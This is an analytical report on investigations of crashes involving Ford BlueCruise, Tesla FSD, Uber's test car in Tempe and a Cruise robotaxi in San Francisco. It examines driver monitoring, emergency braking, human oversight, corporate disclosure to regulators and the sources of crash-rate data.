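
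The driver looked at the road for 1 second out of 5, but the monitoring software recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further warning.

Ford's software defined distraction by the length of a single look away from the road. It started a timer when the driver looked away and gave a warning if the timer reached 5 seconds, but a look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds reset the timer to zero. This driver kept looking up, so the timer kept restarting and did not capture the danger of many shorter looks away. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the periods before the two warnings.

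Another common limit, from NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens, is that a driver should not have to look away from the road for more than 2 seconds at a time. Applying it would not have revealed the problem either, because every recorded look at the screen in those last 5 seconds was shorter than that.

Glances of 0.4 seconds were too short for this hazard. People can spot danger that quickly when they expect it, but drivers have little reason to expect it on an almost empty motorway at night. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of short road clips contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

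A stationary car is also hard to distinguish from a moving one at a distance. The main clue is that it grows larger in the driver's view, and during the look that began at 120 metres, the Honda would have appeared to grow by only about 12%. By the next look, the Honda was 53 metres away. Under the NTSB's assumptions about hard braking, a car at that speed needs a little over 60 metres to stop, so only steering could still have avoided the crash.

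A better timer would have identified this driver as distracted. The European New Car Assessment Programme's criteria, for example, count 10 seconds of looking away within a 30-second period as distraction. But a third warning might not have prevented the crash, because he had looked up after two warnings within half a minute and gone back to the screen both times.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

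Eight days later another Mach-E crashed in hands-free mode, at 3:16 am on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

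For the last 5 seconds before impact, the driver monitoring software recorded the Ford driver as looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. The camera also saved one photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, at the edge of the picture. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone.

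The camera sat on top of the steering column and pointed at the driver's face. It could measure the direction of her eyes but not detect what was between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. A driver looking at a phone held upright on top of the wheel has almost the same eye direction as one looking at the road, and Ford's software treated both as looking at the road.

NTSB investigators tested this at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, in November 2024. They matched the position of the seat, the steering wheel and a volunteer's arms to the photograph, then asked the volunteer to look at different targets while they watched the software's live output. The software correctly recorded a look at the instruments when the volunteer looked at the bare top of the steering wheel, but it recorded a look through the windscreen when the volunteer looked at a phone held there, upright or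 sideways.

The test shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering a warning, but it does not prove that she was doing so. The NTSB never had access to her phone. The phone company's records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but they would not show her use of most apps.

Alcohol makes this crash harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test about three and a half hours afterwards that the driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the state's standard of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. Ford had designed the camera system to detect only distraction. A separate Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, but it does not work during hands-free driving, when a drowsy driver has even less to do.

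It is also less certain than in San Antonio that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The stopped cars were just round a gentle bend, which limited the view to about 160 metres. That gave the Ford driver 5 seconds at her speed, but she would have had nearly 8 at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the cars for part of that time before it swerved. Its driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's main BlueCruise computer stored data from only the last 2 seconds before the crash, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis had moved out of the way.

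The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. This is plausible, but impairment, phone use and speed may have interacted. The San Antonio crash is a clearer example of how partial automation affects a sober driver.

### Why the Fords did not brake

Neither Ford slowed down, although the adaptive cruise control in BlueCruise and the separate automatic emergency braking system could each have slowed the car. Ford lets drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running, but it was on in both cars.

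Ford had designed the cruise control not to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, especially at long range, and a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The restriction reduced that risk, but it also prevented the cruise control from braking for the Honda or the Elantra at the speeds the Fords were travelling.

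Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required the highest level of confidence from the radar and camera together, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The NTSB could see what happened in Philadelphia:

- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis.
- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, it registered no vehicle ahead.
- At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0.
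- In the last 0.2 seconds, it requested a collision warning for the driver, too late to be useful. It never requested emergency braking.

The BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car saved no data about the crash, so no equivalent record exists. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and investigators never found out why the computer had failed to save the data.

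Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary car when travelling at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual was less clear. It stated that emergency braking could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach, and warned that darkness could impair it. The manual did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

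The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. At least for the San Antonio crash, that seems right about the general rule that a driver must watch the road. It is harder to accept about the 65 mph cut-off, which a driver could not have learned from the manual. A driver who had seen BlueCruise slow for stationary cars on slower roads could reasonably expect it to do the same on a motorway. BlueCruise did not meet the requirement to make its limits plain, although nobody can show that a clearer manual would have made either driver watch the road.

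Better emergency braking might have saved lives even with both drivers distracted. The NTSB calculated that emergency braking starting 45 metres before the Honda would have slowed the Ford from 74 mph to about 39 mph by the time it hit. According to research the NTSB cites, this would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%. From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to activate at these speeds, including at night. The NTSB's findings support Bainbridge's argument that an emergency lasting a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

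### Who sets the speed

The Philadelphia driver was traveling 27 mph over the speed limit, and BlueCruise maintained that speed. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match, could have slowed the car. But drivers could use BlueCruise without turning this feature on, and they could also set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

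None of the car's computers recorded whether the feature was on, but the NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going faster than the most permissive setting would allow. With that setting, the car would still have approached the stopped vehicles at up to 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the Ford's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

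The roadworks did not change how BlueCruise operated. Closed or very narrow lanes would normally have switched off the hands-free mode, but a lower speed limit did not. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph. In the mode that required hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked up to 113 mph, far faster than its emergency braking could be expected to handle.

To choose a safe speed, drivers would need to know how much worse the car's sensors perform as it goes faster, so leaving the speed to them may only look like respect for human control. The NTSB wrote that expecting drivers to know this "is not an effective safety strategy." It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to set speed tolerances that reflect the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

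### What Ford's safeguards did and did not do

Ford's BlueCruise had more human-centred features than the Teslas in the earlier cases. The NTSB praised several of them, and IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated the system favourably against its rivals. The crashes revealed shortcomings in three of these features.

Monitoring drivers by camera worked better than measuring steering force. The camera system detected long looks away from the road, as the three warnings before the two crashes show, but it failed when the San Antonio driver divided his attention into short looks. It would also have failed if the Philadelphia driver had placed her phone where the camera could not detect that she was reading it. Better software could fix the timer to account for short looks. The phone is a harder problem, because a camera on the steering column would need to see the driver's hands or detect some other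 sign that the driver is reading a screen.

The NTSB asked Ford to fix both weaknesses in its new cars and to give warnings sooner. It also asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. These changes could help detect more distracted drivers, but even a perfect measurement of where drivers are looking cannot show that they have understood what is ahead.

Ford used geofencing (map-based limits on where a feature works) to allow hands-free driving only on certain motorways, which it calls Blue Zones. This kept the feature off roads with junctions and pedestrians, but both crashes happened inside a Blue Zone. Ford chose the zones by criteria such as mapping, lane width and curves. It did not exclude the combination of darkness and high speed, in which it expected emergency braking to perform poorly. Ford therefore only partly met the requirement to restrict use to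 suitable conditions, and the crashes are not evidence that a stricter restriction would fail. A limit on hands-free speed at night, for example, would have addressed the weakness in emergency braking.

BlueCruise also had cooperative steering, a form of engagement by design that lets the driver make small corrections while the automation stays on. Neither driver was using it. In San Antonio the driver was not touching the wheel, and in Philadelphia the driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that such steering helps only when drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Ford offered a mode that did not require this.

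The NTSB considers engagement by design a stronger approach than instructions and warnings, and asked the Department of Transportation to promote that approach in guidelines for manufacturers. The two crashes support the criticism of warnings but are not evidence that a more engaging design would have worked, because neither driver was using one.

### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

In its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), NHTSA looked for a defect across a group of crashes, unlike the NTSB in its case reports. The system relies entirely on cameras, and the issue was that a driver can look at the road and still not know that the car can no longer detect it.

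Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the results of the first stage, which ended on 18 March 2026. By then NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023.

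In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA finished the first stage, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla said that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks there may have been more.

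Drivers can see fog, but they cannot tell how much it has reduced what the cameras can see. Low sun that is only a nuisance to the driver might hide a car from the software completely. Tesla instructs drivers to supervise at all times, but if the display looks normal and the steering stays smooth, they have little reason to take over. Bainbridge's rule that automation should fail in an obvious way applies here, because drivers cannot tell from a general list of limitations which one matters at that moment.

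NHTSA has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, but has not yet determined that the cars are defective. In July 2026, the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that a recall could affect 3.2 million cars, up from the 2.4 million covered by the first stage. The nine crashes show one way the system can fail, but nobody can calculate how often this happens without knowing how far Teslas drove in fog and glare.

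### Katy: when the driver overrides the car

The drivers in the Ford crashes could have overridden the automation but did not, whereas the driver in the Katy, Texas, crash did override it. That crash killed a woman in her home.

At about 8 pm on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street, crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, states that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street's speed limit was 30 mph, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the findings.

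Tesla had given much the same account within days. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash. The newspaper also reported that police said the driver was not drunk and had told them the self-driving software was on. His statement does not necessarily contradict the car's data, since he had engaged the software before he overrode it.

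Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The woman's family sued the driver and Tesla (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026). NHTSA is also looking into the crash, according to the Associated Press.

Preliminary findings can change. In the NTSB's first account of the San Antonio crash, a witness said the Honda's tail and hazard lights were off. The NTSB's page on the crash still includes this statement, but the final report found that some of the Honda's lights were probably on. After an earlier Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from a preliminary report.

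The data from Katy show how the accelerator moved, but not why. The driver may have pressed it on purpose, mistaken it for the brake, or suffered a medical emergency. The reason matters for the design. If he mistook the pedal, he may have been trying to stop the car when it accelerated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would then count this as a failure of control, even though the car followed his input exactly.

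The crash is weak evidence against partial automation itself, because an ordinary car would also have accelerated if its driver had pressed the pedal to the floor. It is better evidence against giving drivers an unlimited right to override the software. Drivers need some ability to override because software makes mistakes, and a driver who sees a child in the road must be able to brake regardless of what the software is doing. But full acceleration on a 30 mph street does not correct such a mistake, and people outside the car bear much of the risk.

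A car could always obey the brake but limit the accelerator when its sensors detect a building or a person directly ahead. Shneiderman's breath-test lock is based on the same reasoning.

However, the sensors can be wrong. Ford restricted its cruise control because of false detections, and a car that would not accelerate because of a false detection could leave its driver stranded on a level crossing or in front of a lorry. A short delay or a reduction in power would be safer than a complete block, and the driver would need a clear way to override it. Even these measures would require the car to recognise a house more reliably than the Ford in Philadelphia recognised a stopped car.

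## Investigations of crashes in test cars and driverless taxis

The drivers in the Ford crashes were customers, whom a manufacturer can warn but cannot train or dismiss. A company testing its own automated driving system can choose the person at the wheel, pay them to watch the road and film them doing it. Uber had all these advantages when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Five years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had nobody on board to stop it when it dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

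### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. Uber had fitted the Volvo with its own automated driving system, which had been driving for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

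The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
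| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
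| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road.

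The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard and left it to the operators. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and Vasquez and others told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers during tests.

### One second of doing nothing

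At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had set out what should happen next:

1. An emergency meant that avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit.
2. The system then held back from braking for 1 second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second.
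3. If permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not meant to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash.

Uber called the pause "action suppression". Uber was worried about false alarms, as Ford was with its cruise control. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

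A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would have achieved little. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds and kept to Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the higher limit that Uber adopted later. By then the software had wasted 4.4 seconds. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 0.6 metres to get clear, so slight braking a few seconds earlier might have saved her.

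The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which the pedestrian braking was designed. Still, the conflict between the two systems was solvable, and after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes.

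### The person Uber relied on

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Her last look began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood near the road with a bicycle, and could see her from 194 metres away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test probably overstates how early an attentive operator would have seen Herzberg. But nothing blocked Vasquez's view in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash,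 and streetlights lit Herzberg's path.

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on, so she had many chances to see that it usually worked. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Besides recording data, the second person could have noticed a hazard, or a colleague watching television.

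Uber's managers could review the camera footage, but they did so infrequently and usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's rule on phone use and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

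Live monitoring would have helped more with the Uber operator's habit of looking away than with her last glance before the crash. Ford's later system, which warns after 5 seconds of looking away, would have reacted to her 26.5-second look away. But its last warning on the night of the crash would have sounded at about the moment she looked up anyway. A supervisor who had seen the earlier warnings could have taken her off the road. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds, and it went back to two people per car.

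The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed two further contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of drug use, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The state did not require companies to apply for permission before testing with an operator on board.

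### Safeguards that depended on each other

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, went back over the crash using 48 documents, and sorted its causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew and did not know) and cultural. Several of the patterns he identifies describe safeguards that worked only if another one did:

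- "Vigilance dependencies" are functions that rely on someone paying attention at every moment. Uber's software could fail to brake because an operator was supposed to.
- "Invisible automation" leaves that person without the information they need. Vasquez received no signal that the software had detected an emergency and was holding back.
- "Supervisory degradation" is a weakening of the arrangements for supervision, such as the change from two operators to one.
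- "Test permeabilities" let unfinished software reach public roads. Uber could release a new version without first putting it through a fixed set of track tests.

Together, these patterns show that human control was poorly applied. Uber kept Vasquez in the car with working brakes and a steering wheel, but gave her a long, monotonous task with no warning and no colleague. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

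Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single crash. Nearly half of the documents were press reports, some of which drew on unnamed company sources. Sorting causes into groups cannot show which one mattered most. The simulations do this better, although they came from companies with an interest in the results. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Either better prediction or the factory brakes could have prevented the death, even with Vasquez still looking at the console.

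### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the reputation of a complex automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though the operator had only limited control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that gave a misleading reading.

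The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also came to light only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

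The Tempe crash fits that description. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might be charged. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

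Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging app on her company phone, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software helped to distract her. But she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, which recorded no such activity. Because of her plea, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

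The concept only partly explains the criminal case. It concerns people who are blamed for something they could not control, and Vasquez probably could have prevented this crash by doing her job. The difference in outcome does fit. Uber had more opportunities to prevent the death than she did, over a longer period and with less time pressure, but only she was convicted. The company faced other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, Uber closed its Tempe operation, and the NTSB set out the company's failings in public.

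The Tempe crash shows the danger of meeting only half of the requirement that a person be both able to intervene and answerable. Vasquez was clearly answerable, but the company had done little to keep her able to intervene.

### San Francisco: the second movement

Cruise's taxis had no operator who could be blamed for a crash. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty one was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then started to cross it against the signal.

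Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The engineering company Exponent wrote a technical appendix. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one account. These times come from that account.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The taxi is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
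| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
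| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise's managers stressed that the Nissan had caused the crash, and its driver did flee the scene, but the taxi could have responded better at several points. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but its software did not account for possible collisions between other road users. Exponent found that the taxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

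The taxi had also accelerated towards her while she was in its lane, because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk or take other action for their safety. The law's wording leaves some room for argument, since she had left the lane well before the taxi reached her. The more practical objection is that accelerating left the taxi less time to respond when something went wrong.

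The software classified the collision as a side impact. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, and the taxi's body blocked the lidar's view of much of the space close to it. The taxi then pulled over, as it was supposed to do after a minor collision. Engineers call the goal of this manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash.

The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph as it pulled over. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped early only because her trapped body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

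### A decision that could have waited

The design gave no person the power to keep the taxi still. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within 5 seconds of the impact and could see the emergency, but the taxi was already moving by then.

This case complicates Bainbridge's argument for automating whatever has to happen within seconds. Braking for the woman had to be automatic, but Cruise could have left the decision to move the taxi afterwards to a person, because a stopped car can usually wait for someone to look. Cruise automated that decision too, although it suited people better than software. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

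Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests that Cruise could have kept a safety driver on board while the technology was still developing. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that such a driver would have prevented the first impact. A driver might still have prevented the dragging, because even a distracted person notices a collision, and Vasquez braked within a second of the impact in Tempe.

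A taxi that stops and waits can block traffic or a fire engine, and Cruise had already been criticised for both. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, a feature meant to help people outside the car injured one of them. The requirement to design for people outside the car has to cover a person trapped under it as well as the traffic waiting behind.

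The remote staff might not have made the right decision. One of them later described seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. But the remote centre reported the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team gave it a low severity rating on that basis. Cruise took two hours to raise the rating. A bystander called the emergency services, and nothing in the investigation shows that the remote staff or anyone else working for Cruise did so.

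The emergency crew had to supervise the automation while they freed the woman. They used the taxi's communication system to ask the remote centre to keep the car in place, whereas a driver at the scene could have handed them the keys.

### What Cruise told regulators

Contractors were best placed to know about the dragging. One went to the scene, found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the taxi, and took photographs. Senior managers in San Francisco were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, when an engineer looked at data from the remote centre.

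By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Its staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw all of it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw a version that stopped before the taxi hit the woman.

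NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Cruise included it in a third report on 2 November, along with a recall of 950 vehicles. Federal crash data comes from reports like these, so an omission can make a crash look less serious to anyone who relies on the text.

California's DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts.

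Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That conclusion needs some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators, and could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

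Cruise first blamed the Nissan driver, who deserved much of the blame but whose actions did not explain why the taxi had moved off again. Elish had already described a similar pattern in Google's early tests, where other drivers were blamed for collisions that the automated car's unusual driving may have helped cause. Quinn Emanuel attributed Cruise's first incomplete report to a paralegal working with little oversight. Like Vasquez, the paralegal was the person most directly involved, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that omitted the dragging.

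Senior managers at Cruise eventually lost their jobs, which makes the case at least a partial counterexample to the moral crumple zone. But they lost them mainly over what the company disclosed, and much less over the decision to let a taxi move after hitting someone.

### Taxis since Cruise

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. The crash again raised the question of speed. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It also said it had called the emergency services and the car had stayed until police let it leave.

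If Waymo's account is right, that response was much better than Cruise's. But the comparison with a human driver mostly concerns reaction time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school with children present. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the child appeared. Waymo's cars had already drawn scrutiny for passing stopped school buses.

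Tesla's early taxi crashes are harder to judge because the company withheld the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA as confidential business information. When the service began in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in each car, but outsiders could not tell whether the employee had tried to intervene, had done so too late or had played no part in the crash. That also made it difficult to judge how much these employees had contributed to safety before Tesla began to run cars without them.

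In September 2026 NHTSA turned its attention to Tesla's Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee on board has no ordinary way to take over, as Uber expected Vasquez to do, and a police officer cannot get in and drive it out of the way. Tesla's staff can drive it remotely, which gives them more control over a stuck car than Cruise's remote staff had. But a remote driver who cannot see under the car could drag someone trapped there, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over in San Francisco. After a collision, someone at the scene may have to check under the car before anyone moves it.

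## Crash counts and crash rates on public roads

Investigating a single crash can explain why a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street, but it can't show whether driverless taxis hurt more or fewer people than the drivers they replace. That comparison requires a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Both numbers are hard to obtain for automated cars, and the companies that build or run the cars supply much of the data.

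### Where the numbers come from

Researchers use four main sources:

| Source | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Certain crashes in which automation was on shortly beforehand | No mileage, and companies do not hear of every crash |
| Police reports | Crashes that someone reported, usually above a damage threshold | Many crashes are missing, and researchers often cannot tell whether automation was on |
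| Insurance claims | Damage and injuries for which someone claimed | Little detail about the road or the type of crash |
| Company data | Whatever the company decides to publish | The company chooses the definitions and the comparison |

NHTSA set up the Standing General Order mainly to find defects. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so switching it off just before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting.

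In its early versions, the Order made operators of driverless cars report almost any contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, found one report of a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A human driver would not call the police about that. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, changed the rules in several ways:

- Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the limit used to be one day.
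- Operators of driverless cars report their other crashes monthly, according to NHTSA.
- They no longer have to report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, the Automotive Service Association told its members.
- Makers of partial automation no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports complained that the amendment did little about companies that underreport.

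The new damage threshold brings the reports closer to police data, but it also prevents direct comparison of counts from before and after June 2025. A fall in reported crashes that summer could come entirely from the new rules. The Order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA applied that March to continue the reporting for another three years.

Some partial-automation crashes probably never reach the database because manufacturers do not hear about all of them, as the NTSB concluded after the BlueCruise investigations. A manufacturer that hears about more of its crashes will appear to have more. Cars can also fail to record what happened, as the BlueCruise computer in San Antonio did. Police may need the manufacturer's help to find out whether automation was on, and they might never ask for it after a less serious crash.

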